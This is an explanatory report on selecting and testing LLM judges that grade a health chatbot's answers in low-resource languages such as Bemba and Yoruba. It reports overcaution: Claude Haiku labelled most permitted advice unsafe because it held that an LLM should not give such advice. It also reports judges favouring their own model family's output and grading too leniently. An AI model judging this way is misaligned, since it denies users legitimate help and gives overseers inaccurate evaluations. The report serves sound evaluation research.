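### The same model family or another

The judge should preferably come from a different family than the chatbot and the generator, since models tend to favor their own output. According to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), this self-preference is weaker in larger models but also occurs in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Rewriting all the answers in a uniform style reduced the self-preference. This is risky in a low-resource language, because the rewriting model may correct mistakes that the judge should find, or add new ones.

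Many researchers can't or don't use a judge from a different company than the chatbot. Of the 33 papers in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ten used GPT models as their only judges. For some languages, the only model that reads them well may also be the one behind the chatbot. Language skill should come first, because a judge from another company is no improvement if it can't read the responses. The team can then estimate the judge's self-preference by including some responses from a different chatbot in the human-labelled sample and checking whether the judge is more lenient than people are towards its own family.

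A model's skill at judging in English is only a rough guide to its skill in the target language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose which of two answers to an exam question was correct, in 15 languages. The models ranked much the same in every language, so a good judge in English was usually one of the better ones elsewhere. But Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two best open models, did little better than guessing in some Yoruba and Swahili tests.

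### Instructions in English or the target language

The evidence mostly favors giving a judge its instructions in English, even when the responses are in another language, such as Yoruba. Zubiaga and colleagues found that judges did better with English rubrics than with translated ones on the matching data. When all the judges were tested with English rubrics, those trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained with translated ones. On FLASK, the choice made little difference to the correlations. Anugraha and colleagues also got the best results with English instructions, although training narrowed the gap.

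Mehrabi and colleagues offer the most direct comparison for low-resource languages. Their judges scored about 12,500 machine translations in 11 African languages, and people had also scored these translations. The table shows the rank correlations between the judges' scores and the human scores for four of the prompts.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
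|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, describing the judge as an expert translator | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| English, with a note not to penalise other languages | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Target language | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Translate into English, then judge | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Instructions in the target language worked best for Gemma and worst for Aya, although Aya's developers had trained it specifically for multilingual use. When the instructions changed from English to Yoruba, the average score Aya gave the same texts fell by more than 2 points on a 5-point scale. Bad translations of the prompts may explain some of this, since native speakers had checked them only for some languages, such as French and Catalan. The wording also differed, in that the Catalan prompt addressed the judge as an expert and the plain English prompt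 didn't.

English instructions are also practical because everyone on the health team can read them and no one needs a translator to change the rubric. The team can still include words in the target language where they help, such as local names for common medicines or acceptable spellings. If the team has enough human labels, testing instructions in the target language takes little extra work.

### The original text or an English translation

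A judge that grades an English translation works in its strongest language, and the team can read exactly what it graded. But the translation may turn a response that no native speaker would understand into clear English, or garble a good one.

In the table above, translating first gave the worst average result, and no judge did well with it. This is limited evidence against the method, because the prompt told the judge to translate the text "mentally" before scoring it, so a model with weak Yoruba had to rely on its own weak translation. The task was also to grade translations, and a judge can't assess a text's fluency in Yoruba from an English version. Translating first with a separate, stronger system might work better for judging whether medical advice is safe.

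In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B graded how far responses endorsed limits on rights, once in the original language and once in English translation. The two sets of scores were close for languages with a lot of text. For Zulu, the judge found more endorsement in the English translations and gave more extreme scores. Without human labels, we can't tell which set of Zulu scores was better.

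Burkert and colleagues use a round-trip test that shows the judges only English text, so the judges don't have to read the target language. On the hard items, the judges' agreement, measured by alpha, was higher for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, than for German (0.90 against 0.67). Alpha was probably higher because the Dzongkha translations varied more in quality, so it doesn't show that Dzongkha is easier to judge. The judges gave identical scores less often in Dzongkha than in German.

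One compromise is to use the translation only as an aid. To avoid translation bias, the method in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) creates a checklist, then gives the judge the untranslated response for the final verdict. The health team could also run the judge on both the original and the translation, and send responses with conflicting verdicts to a native speaker. The judge can assess language quality only from the original.

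### With or without a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the response with, so its verdict depends less on its own knowledge. When Doddapaneni and colleagues trained a judge without references, its kappa fell by 0.06 to 0.09 in every language, such as from 0.74 to 0.66 in Bengali. The references don't need translating. In French, the only language where they tried both, the judge did about as well with English references (0.75) as with French ones (0.73).

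These gains may be larger than a team would see in practice. GPT-4o wrote the test answers with the reference in its prompt, so a weak answer was often a worse version of the reference. A real chatbot may give sound advice that looks nothing like the reference. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a reference made little difference when Gemini 3 Flash graded translations into five languages, including Khmer and Javanese. Correlations with human scores changed by less than 0.07, and not consistently for the better. But a judge of translations can check them against the source text, while a judge of health advice has only the question.

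Judges also sometimes ignore the reference. When Doddapaneni and colleagues examined the largest errors, they found that on reasoning questions the judge often solved the problem itself and graded by its own solution, which was frequently wrong in the low-resource languages. Long inputs also caused problems, because Llama splits Telugu text into many small pieces and about 20% of the Telugu examples exceeded the judge's length limit. A team should check that its judge receives the whole response, since important warnings often come at the end.

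Writing a full reference answer to each of 1,000 questions would be expensive for the health team. A nurse could instead write a few lines in English for each type of question, stating what a safe response must include and what it must never say. For a child's fever, these lines might list the signs that require a clinic visit and the medicines to avoid. The chatbot could then word its advice in different ways.

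### Pass/fail, scores or pairs

Pass/fail labels fit the decision the health team has to make, and the team can compare them with the annotators' labels using sensitivity and specificity. Scores carry more detail, but judges use the scale differently from people. In the Bashkir study, the judges' average scores for the models ranged from 1.89 to 2.89, while native speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. With a pass mark of 3, every model would have failed on the judges' scores, including the one whose language native speakers rated 3.82. Fine-tuned judges can instead overuse the ends of the scale. On FLASK, the judges that Zubiaga and colleagues trained with English rubrics gave too many 1s and 5s.

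A judge's scale can also shift between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges give higher scores in lower-resource languages, but Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found lower ones. In either case, a 4 in Bemba may not mean the same as a 4 in English, so the team needs to use human labels to set the pass mark separately for each language.

Pairwise comparison doesn't require a pass mark and is useful for deciding whether a new version of the chatbot is better than the old one. In addition to the position bias described earlier, it strengthens a judge's preference for long answers and an authoritative tone, according to research cited by Zubiaga and colleagues. Pairwise rankings can also disagree with direct scores, as they did in Bashkir. For a release decision, the health team should use pass/fail labels and keep pairwise comparison for choosing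 between versions that both pass.

### One criterion at a time or all together

The judge should answer the same three questions as the annotators, on the language used, clarity and safety. A judge may be useful for only some of these questions, and a single overall score would hide this. The Bashkir study recommends using LLM judges as an extra signal on grammar and coherence, but relying on native speakers to assess the quality of the language itself.

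Asking the judge for more detail doesn't always improve its overall score. Mehrabi and colleagues tried a prompt that made the judge score and justify each criterion before giving an overall score. Scores varied more between languages with this prompt than with the plain one, but almost all of the increase came from Gemma. Instead of asking for an overall score, the team can combine the judge's separate answers by the same rule it uses for the annotators.

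The three questions can go in one prompt or in separate prompts. Separate prompts cost about three times as much, but they prevent a clumsy sentence from lowering the judge's score for the medical advice. A reasonable approach is to give safety its own prompt and combine the other two questions.

### Known biases

**Length.** *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing, among the documented faults of LLM judges. A health chatbot could score higher by attaching the same three paragraphs of general advice to every response, which would make it harder to use on a small phone. The rubric can state that length earns no credit. To test whether this works, the team can take responses that humans rejected and check whether the judge accepts long ones more often than short ones.

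**Translated style.** Judges can prefer text that reads like a translation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that GPT-4o favored machine-translated text over text by native writers, most strongly in low-resource languages. A chatbot that composes its answer in English and translates it stiffly might therefore outscore one that writes the way patients speak. Testing the judge on some responses by native speakers would reveal this bias.

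**English replies.** A chatbot may answer in English although the user wrote in another language, and the judge may accept the answer because it is correct and easy to read. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who gave judges one answer in English and one in another language, only one of them correct. They measured the preference for English as

$$\text{preference} = A_{\text{English}} - A_{\text{target}}$$

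where $A_{\text{English}}$ is the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is the English one and $A_{\text{target}}$ its accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language. A judge with no preference would score 0. When the question was in English, most judges favored English answers. When it was in the other language, as it would be for the health team, the result depended on the judge. Aya Expanse almost always favored English, and M-Prometheus almost always favored the other language.

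LLM judges don't always prefer English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four judges a good English answer beside its Chinese translation. They called it a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and when they chose, they chose Chinese more often. This is only weak evidence that judges would treat Bemba fairly, because Chinese has far more text than Bemba.

Checking the language of a reply separately is safer than relying on the judge's overall impression. A language identification program can flag English replies before the judge sees them. Native speakers should review the flagged replies in languages where mixing in English is normal, because a reply with English medical terms may be what the user wants.

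### When to use something else

The survey advises using an LLM judge only if no existing metric is at least as good. A simple program can check for an exact match when a question has a single right answer, as with the health team's questions about the emergency number or the age for a vaccination. The team could also have the chatbot end each test response with a code for "stay at home", "see a clinic" or "emergency", and compare the code with a nurse's choice. This tests the chatbot's decision but not whether the text above the code is clear. Exact match is too strict for free text, where a correct number may appear as a word or in a different script.

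If there are reference answers in the target language, the team can also calculate chrF, which compares short sequences of characters:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the response's character sequences that also occur in the reference, $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the response, and $\beta$, often 2, gives more weight to $R$. A chatbot can give excellent advice in different words from the reference and get a low score, so chrF is a poor measure of quality for health responses. The survey recommends using it alongside the judge because it can catch text in the wrong language variety. If the references are in Kanuri and the chatbot writes fluent Hausa, a judge that confuses the two may still rate the responses highly, but their chrF scores should be unusually low.

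A different approach is to test whether a text does its job. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, avoid LLM judges because they consider them unreliable outside a few high-resource languages. Instead, two copies of the same model have to solve a task by communicating in the target language, and a program checks whether they succeeded. There are three tasks:

1. **Twenty questions.** One copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 candidates and asks up to 20 yes/no questions in the target language to find it.
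2. **Reading by proxy.** One copy has a text, and the other has a multiple-choice question about it. The second copy asks up to ten yes/no questions in the target language and then picks one of four answers.
3. **Code reconstruction.** One copy describes a short computer program in the target language, and the other rebuilds it from the description. The new program has to pass the original's tests.

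In the first two tasks, the copy that answers can reply only with "yes", "no" or "maybe", in English. A language identification program checks the questions and descriptions, and the attempt fails if they are in the wrong language. Since the program recognises 2,102 languages, the method could in principle cover all of them.

Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages. GPT-4o guessed the secret word 76% of the time in English and 45% of the time on average in ten low-resource languages, including Hausa, Somali and Yoruba. Its score fell from 86% to 59% on the reading task, where random guessing would give 25%, and from 88% to 75% on the programming task. The results correlated above 0.75 with three established benchmarks. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because strong models and well-supported languages tend to do better on almost any test.

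The method measures whether communication succeeds, so a clumsy question counts as much as an elegant one. It can also miss errors that both copies share. If both treat the word for hot weather as meaning "fever", communication still succeeds. Song and colleagues read 160 conversations to see why attempts failed, but only in English and Korean.

MUG-Eval could help the team narrow down the candidates for generator and judge in a language without benchmarks, though it can't grade the health chatbot's advice. The team could also adapt the idea by giving a model from another family only the chatbot's response and asking, in English, whether the mother should take her child to a clinic today. If the model's answer differs from the nurse's, either the chatbot's response is wrong or unclear, or the model can't read it. A native speaker can find out which.

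## Testing a judge without human labels

Before paying native speakers to label responses, the health team can rule out bad judges with a few hundred model calls. It can check whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other. It can also damage some responses on purpose and check whether the judge rejects them. Eight of the 33 papers in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* report no check of their judge at all, and three of those eight graded text in low-resource languages.

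### Repeated runs and swapped order

The easiest check is to have the judge grade the same 100 responses five times, using the settings planned for the real test. If many verdicts change between runs, they are partly random. Stable verdicts don't prove the judge is accurate, since Norman and colleagues found judges that were consistent but position-biased.

For pairwise comparison, the team should also swap the order of the two responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 judges and separately measured how stable verdicts are when repeated, how often the same response wins after a swap, and whether the judge favours one position. A judge can show little overall preference for either position and still change many verdicts after a swap. In *BabelJudge*, a small Qwen model changed its verdict on 52% of Swahili pairs after a swap, yet the good response won only 8 percentage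 points more often in one position than in the other. Ignoring ties, this would happen if the model chose the first response in both orders for 22% of pairs and the second in both orders for 30%.

A pass/fail judge grades only one response at a time, so there is no response order to swap. The team can instead reverse the order of the two labels in the prompt.

### The same content in several languages

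A judge should give a response and its faithful translation the same verdict. To test this, the team can translate 100 English responses, some good and some bad, and have the judge grade both versions. The team then compares the share accepted in each language and counts how many verdicts changed from accept to reject and from reject to accept. Comparing the shares matters even for a judge that does well in pairwise comparison. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, found that such judges can score languages so differently that a single pass mark leads to very different acceptance rates.

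The translations have to keep the mistakes in the bad responses, because fixing the worse answer also changes the correct verdict. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error. In Bemba, a machine translation is more likely to ruin a good response than to fix a bad one. If it does, the judge is right to reject the response. A native speaker should therefore read at least the translations on which the verdict changed.

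Some verdicts change even between languages that models handle well. When Yin's four judges compared 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mix of the two, 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts differed from the English ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in English but wrong in Chinese on about 9% of comparisons, and the reverse on about 5%. But it changed its verdict on 13.6% of the English pairs when only the order of the answers changed. The health team needs a similar baseline from a well-supported language. It would be ordinary for 14% of verdicts to change in Bemba, but 40% would be a good reason to drop the judge.

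### Five judges in 25 languages

Fu and Liu applied this check to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, all old models now. The judges graded answers to questions about a text, solutions to maths problems, translations, summaries and lines of dialogue. The five datasets cover 25 languages, all with far more digital text than Bemba. To get the same content in every language, Fu and Liu had the judges grade the datasets' own reference answers, so every answer was supposed to be correct. The judges first labelled each answer correct or incorrect, then graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa.

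In their abstract, Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable judges in many languages. But the 50 kappas in the main table of the paper's first version average 0.21 (0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades). Only GPT-4o comes close to 0.3, with an average of 0.29. The published version, from November 2025, still has "approximately 0.3" in its abstract. Its tables may differ from the first version's, because the survey lists a Gemini model among the judges and the first version has none.

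Either average is a poor guide to how often the judges contradicted themselves. When every answer is correct, a good judge accepts nearly everything, and the kappa paradox pushes its kappa down. On the questions about a text, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Its chance agreement was $0.9767^2 + 0.0233^2 = 0.954$, so the share of language pairs with the same verdict must have been

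$$0.954 + 0.14 \times (1 - 0.954) \approx 0.96$$

The same calculation for three other results shows how little kappa reveals about this share.

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Language pairs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 92% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 54% | 0.15 | 58% |

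GPT-3.5 and Llama have almost the same kappa, but Llama's judgments contradicted each other about ten times as often as GPT-3.5's. GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, although it rejected a third of the reference summaries.

The low kappas still contain some information. When GPT-3.5 rejected an answer in one language, it accepted the same answer in another about 84% of the time, so its few mistakes depended mostly on the language. When GPT-4o rejected a summary in one language, it accepted the same summary in another only about 30% of the time, which suggests that it objected to the content. Fu and Liu suspect that it applied stricter standards. Some of the reference summaries may also have been bad.

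The test contains no wrong answers, so it can't detect leniency, and a judge that accepts everything would score 100%. Fu and Liu acknowledge this gap and explain that wrong answers with exact parallels in many languages are hard to get.

Fu and Liu also used Cohen's kappa to compare the verdicts in each language with those in English. Spanish and German reached 0.30 to 0.61 on the questions about a text, while Telugu fell to 0.002 on the maths problems. A value near zero means that the English verdicts didn't help to predict the Telugu ones. We can't tell from it, or from the kappas in the table, how many verdicts differed. Fu and Liu attribute the 0.002 to Llama 3.3, although they list only GPT-4o, Qwen and Aya for this comparison.

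Four other findings could affect how a team sets up its judge:

- **Model size.** Larger Qwen models weren't steadily more consistent, and on translations the 14B model beat the 72B one. The largest Aya model did better than the smaller ones, but only slightly on translations.
- **Multilingual training.** Aya, which had the most of it, was no more consistent than Qwen. One model is thin evidence, since Aya and Qwen differ in many other ways.
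- **Explanations.** Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa in all four comparisons, from 0.25 to 0.32 in the best case and by less than 0.02 in the other three. Fu and Liu tested this on only two tasks.
- **Grades.** Kappa was lower for grades than for yes/no verdicts in 20 of 25 cases. This is partly because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement.

The explanation is worth requesting anyway, because it helps a native speaker to see why a verdict changed.

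### Six judges on safety

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, ran a similar check on tasks closer to the health team's. They used 300 requests for advice or decisions on matters such as credit, hiring and visas, and 56 about violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses. They translated everything into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Six judges then answered six yes/no questions about each response, including whether it was safe. The table shows how consistent each judge's safety labels were across the six languages.

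| Judge | Advice, same label | Advice, alpha | Violence, same label | Violence, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | Undefined | 85% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |
| Command A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |

GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the advice, gave all of it the same safety label in every language, so its labels were perfectly consistent but useless for telling safe advice from unsafe. Claude Haiku changed its label most often but had the highest alpha, because it used both labels often. A team that picked its judge by raw consistency would have chosen GPT-4o-mini.

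Some of the inconsistency is unrelated to which language the advice is in. When the researchers reworded the English advice in ten ways, Gemini's safety labels matched 78% of the time, less often than they did across languages. But some rewordings changed how confident the advice sounded, and a judge might reasonably find a more confident version less safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts. In one case, Gemini rated a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although it lacked them too. Gemini was generally better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. This is worrying for health advice, where the most dangerous fault may be a failure to say when to go to a clinic.

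### Planted errors

Consistency checks can't identify a judge that accepts everything. For that, the team needs bad responses, and it can make them by damaging good ones. *BabelJudge* does this automatically. It takes a good reference answer, damages a copy, and asks the judge which of the two is better. There are five kinds of damage:

1. Cut sentences from the end.
2. Shuffle the sentences.
3. Change the numbers.
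4. Remove names and other capitalised words.
5. Add repeated sentences, which makes the worse answer longer.

The only judge tested was a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B that runs on a laptop. It gave 200 verdicts in each language, in a test that used ten reference answers per language, two levels of damage and both orders.

| Language | Chose the undamaged answer | Same verdict after a swap | Preferred the padded answer | Reliability score |
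|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 63% | 8% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 84% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 18% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 18% | 0.550 |

The last column combines the others:

$$R = (0.6a + 0.4c)\,(1 - 0.8|\Delta|)\,(1 - 0.7\max(0,\,2v - 1))$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct choices, $c$ the share of pairs with the same verdict after a swap, $\Delta$ the difference in the undamaged answer's win rate between the two positions, and $v$ the share of padded answers that the judge preferred. *BabelJudge* recommends a score of at least 0.65 before using a judge, which would rule out this judge for Swahili. But the weights are arbitrary, and the last factor lowers the score only if the judge prefers more than half of the padded answers, which didn't happen in any language.

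In the paper's own table, the combined score differs by 16.4 points between Hindi and Swahili, slightly less than the 17.5-point gap in accuracy. This contradicts the paper's main claim, that the score reveals a 23-point gap that accuracy understates. The separate columns are more useful than the combined score. They suggest that this judge is poor in every language, since even in English it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs after a swap. Ten reference answers are too few to compare languages precisely.

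#### Checking the damaged items

A faulty test can make a good judge look bad. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, reports that a model called GLM picked the true answer over an invented one 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. A wrong setting had cut off the invented answers after about two words, and 12% of them were exact copies of the true answer. After Ballı fixed the setting, GLM chose correctly every time. Before the fix, the Turkish result had held up when the sample grew from 50 to 500. GLM had also made no mistakes when a different model wrote the invented answers, which looked like an effect of how the two models interact.

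Larger samples and further experiments had only made the false result more convincing. Ballı found the fault by reading the items, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from every language and generator before calculating anything. If 30% of the items are faulty, a sample of 15 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. Similarly, Datta and Baitalik (2026) report in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* that an apparent penalty for cautiously worded answers largely disappeared after they repaired their multilingual templates.

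When a program plants the errors, it can also compare each damaged text with the original and flag any that are identical. In a small test, this caught all 20 faulty items among 50. This check would help *BabelJudge*, because the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, so removing capitalised words may leave the text unchanged.

Planting an error in a text doesn't always make it worse. *DaLA* (2025) planted grammar mistakes in Danish sentences, modelled on mistakes that people make. About 96% of the altered sentences were ungrammatical, but only 80% of those with an altered genitive were, so a judge that accepts the other 20% is right. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) planted factual errors in highly rated responses and discarded 34 cases because reviewers couldn't find the error. Discarding them makes the test fairer but may also remove the hardest items, and the judges already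 struggled with the subtler errors that remained.

#### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The errors in *BabelJudge* are mostly unlike the typical faults of text generated in a low-resource language. Someone who reads no Swahili could often spot a missing ending, a repeated sentence or a changed number by comparing the two texts, and so could a judge with very weak Swahili. The typical faults of generated text are wrong verb forms, words from a neighbouring language and words with the wrong meaning, and finding those requires knowing the language. Failing this test is therefore a strong reason to reject a judge, but passing it is weak evidence that the judge can read the language.

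The health team can base a better test on the faults that native speakers found in the generated conversations. The team takes 50 good responses and has a native speaker add one serious error to a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, the word for hot weather in place of "fever", a verb form that reverses who should take the medicine, or a deleted warning. The judge then grades the originals and the altered copies one at a time, as it will in the real test. If it catches 30 of the 50 errors, its true catch rate for such errors is probably between 46% and 72%, which is too low for medical advice. The team also needs the grades on the originals, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every error.

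The team can also plant one, two and four errors in the same response and check that scores fall as the number of errors rises. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports a related experiment in which DeepSeek R1 graded the reasoning of fact-checking models given intact or corrupted evidence. The scores ranged from 19 out of 25 with intact English evidence to 7.85 with heavily altered Romanian evidence. They often fell less than the models' accuracy did, perhaps because the judge missed some of the worse reasoning.

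*MM-Eval* may save some of this work for the languages it covers. It is a ready-made test of judges in 18 languages, with an additional part on language consistency that covers 122.

### Comparing several judges

If two judges give the same response different pass/fail labels, one of them is wrong. Running three or four candidates on the same responses is thus a cheap way to find problems, but it doesn't show which judge to reject. On whether the advice in their study was safe, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an alpha between the six judges of −0.04 in both English and Telugu. The disagreement was as bad in English, so weak Telugu can't be the main reason. Claude Haiku called most of the advice unsafe because it thought an LLM shouldn't give such advice at all. For violence, the judges agreed better, with an alpha of 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. (The French and Farsi results for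 advice are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

In a low-resource language, the judge that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that interprets the text correctly. The team should have a native speaker review some of the disputed responses before dropping that judge.

A common alternative to choosing one judge is to let several vote. Fu and Liu tried this with their three open models and report that the majority vote was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three in eight of ten comparisons. (The kappas in their main table give nine, because Aya's value for graded maths there is lower than the minimum they list.) But the vote beat the best of the three on only two of the five yes/no tasks and on none of the graded ones. Voting is therefore useful when a team doesn't know which judge is good, because it reduces the risk of relying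 on the worst one. If the team does know, adding the other two is likely to make the results worse.

Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes, and LLMs often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label English sentence pairs, for example by whether one sentence implied the other, and compared the labels with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the same formula as for correlated faults in a conversation, the nine judges were equivalent to $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

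Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost always have been right when they all agreed. People often disagree on these items, so the figure may be higher for clear-cut questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten open models, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. It also warns against counting each vote as separate evidence, which produced a statistically significant result in 79% of samples of 100 response pairs, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

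Both studies mostly cover English or other well-supported languages. The correlation between judges' errors could easily be higher in Bemba, since the models learned the language from much of the same text. With a correlation of 0.7, nine judges would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

A team can also have one judge grade the same response in several languages and take the majority verdict. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), this raised accuracy by about a point on four of six datasets but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two. If a judge is good in English but bad in Bemba, Hausa and Twi, the three weaker verdicts may outvote the English one.

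### Judges that are consistent and wrong

A mistake that a judge makes every time produces no contradiction. For example, a judge that treats the same dose of a medicine as safe for adults and small children will approve the dangerous advice on every run and in every language, and other models may make the same mistake. Only a planted error about that dose would expose the problem, and the team would have to think of planting it.

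Mistakes about the target language, such as the misread word for "fever", can go undetected in the same way if the translation system and the other judges share them. A native speaker who labels the chatbot's ordinary responses can find such mistakes without having to predict them.

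## Agreement between judges and humans on response quality

Labels from native speakers show how often the judge is wrong about the chatbot's ordinary responses, and whether it is too lenient or too strict. The health team should compare the judge with its annotators separately for each language and each question they answer about a response, because good agreement in one language or on one question doesn't guarantee good agreement on another.

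### Calculating agreement in one language

Suppose annotators have labelled 200 Bemba responses, accepting 150 and rejecting 50. The judge accepts 140 of the 150 good responses and 30 of the 50 bad ones, so it agrees with the annotators on 160 of 200, a raw agreement of 0.80. It accepts 85% of all responses and the annotators accept 75%, which makes chance agreement 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675. Kappa is then

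$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.675}{1 - 0.675} \approx 0.38$$

The judge's sensitivity is 93% and its specificity is 40%. These two figures are more useful to the team than kappa because they show that the judge mostly errs in the chatbot's favour. It accepts 30 bad responses and rejects only 10 good ones, so the chatbot's reported score is 85% when it should be 75%.

The kappa also has a margin of error. A simple approximation of its standard error is

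$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}$$

which is about 0.087 here, so the true kappa is probably between 0.21 and 0.56. If the judge scores 0.50 on 200 Swahili responses, the team can't conclude that it is better at Swahili.

The result is easier to interpret alongside the annotators' kappa with each other in Bemba and the judge's kappa in English on the same kind of response. If the annotators' kappa is also about 0.4, unclear guidelines or difficult responses may be the problem, but if it is 0.7, the problem is probably the judge. The English kappa shows whether the judge struggles with Bemba or with health advice in general.

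Pooling languages in one kappa calculation can make a useless judge look passable. Suppose annotators accept 90% of the English responses and 30% of the Bemba ones, and the judge accepts the same shares but picks the responses at random. Kappa is 0 in each language. If the team pools equal numbers of responses from both languages, raw agreement is 0.70, chance agreement is 0.52 and kappa is about 0.38, as high as in the first example. The judge still can't tell a good response from a bad one in either language, and the pooled kappa is above 0 only because the judge and the annotators both accept a smaller share of the Bemba responses.

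### GPT-4 as an early judge

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests of an LLM judge outside English in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* They had GPT-4 grade about 7,300 texts in nine languages, including Czech, Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese. Three human annotators also graded each text. The criteria included whether the text sounded right to a native speaker, followed the instructions and contained made-up content.

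GPT-4 appeared to agree closely with the human annotators, with F1 scores of 0.97 in English and 0.78 in Japanese, compared with 0.98 and 0.91 among the annotators themselves. But most of the texts were good, and GPT-4 gave most of them the top score. The annotators disagreed with each other on 26% of the texts in Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, and even there GPT-4 almost always gave the top score. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement reflects GPT-4's ability to judge quality rather than its tendency to give high scores.

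The researchers also randomly shuffled 10% of the words in some texts and asked GPT-4 again whether the language was acceptable. GPT-4 didn't lower any Chinese or Japanese scores for texts written from a short prompt. Flexible word order in these languages may partly explain this, but random shuffling should still damage some texts. More detailed instructions slightly lowered GPT-4's scores without improving its agreement with people, and adding graded examples to the prompt made no clear difference.

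GPT-4 also wrote the texts it judged, so self-preference may have raised the scores. All nine languages are in class 4 or 5, so a judge can be too generous even in languages with plenty of text. Hada and colleagues recommended checking an LLM judge against human labels in each language before using it.

### GPT-4 in ten Indian languages

Watts and colleagues extended the test to languages with less text, nine of them low-resource on the 2020 scale. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts per language, five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. GPT-4 judged the responses of 12 to 20 models in each language. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4's average kappa with the annotators was 0.49, close to the 0.54 among the annotators themselves. In direct assessment, which the health team needs most, its average kappa with them was only 0.31, compared with 0.49 among the annotators.

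The averages again hide differences between languages. GPT-4 did particularly badly in Bengali and Odia when it graded single responses, and in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi when it compared two. Bengali is in class 3 and has more text than Odia or Telugu, so a language's class doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will do in it.

GPT-4 was too generous here as well, scoring language and task quality higher than the annotators did. It missed made-up content and was worse than the annotators at detecting grammatical mistakes. It also chose fewer ties. When annotators had found made-up content in both responses, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while the annotators did so in 53%. Watts and colleagues observed that a confidently presented falsehood could mislead GPT-4.

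### Why rankings can hold when single verdicts don't

Despite these errors, GPT-4 ranked the models in much the same order as the annotators did. Watts and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.76 for rankings from pairwise comparison (about 88% of pairs in the same order) and 0.65 for rankings from direct assessment (about 83%). Marathi had one of the lowest kappas in pairwise comparison but a tau of 0.82.

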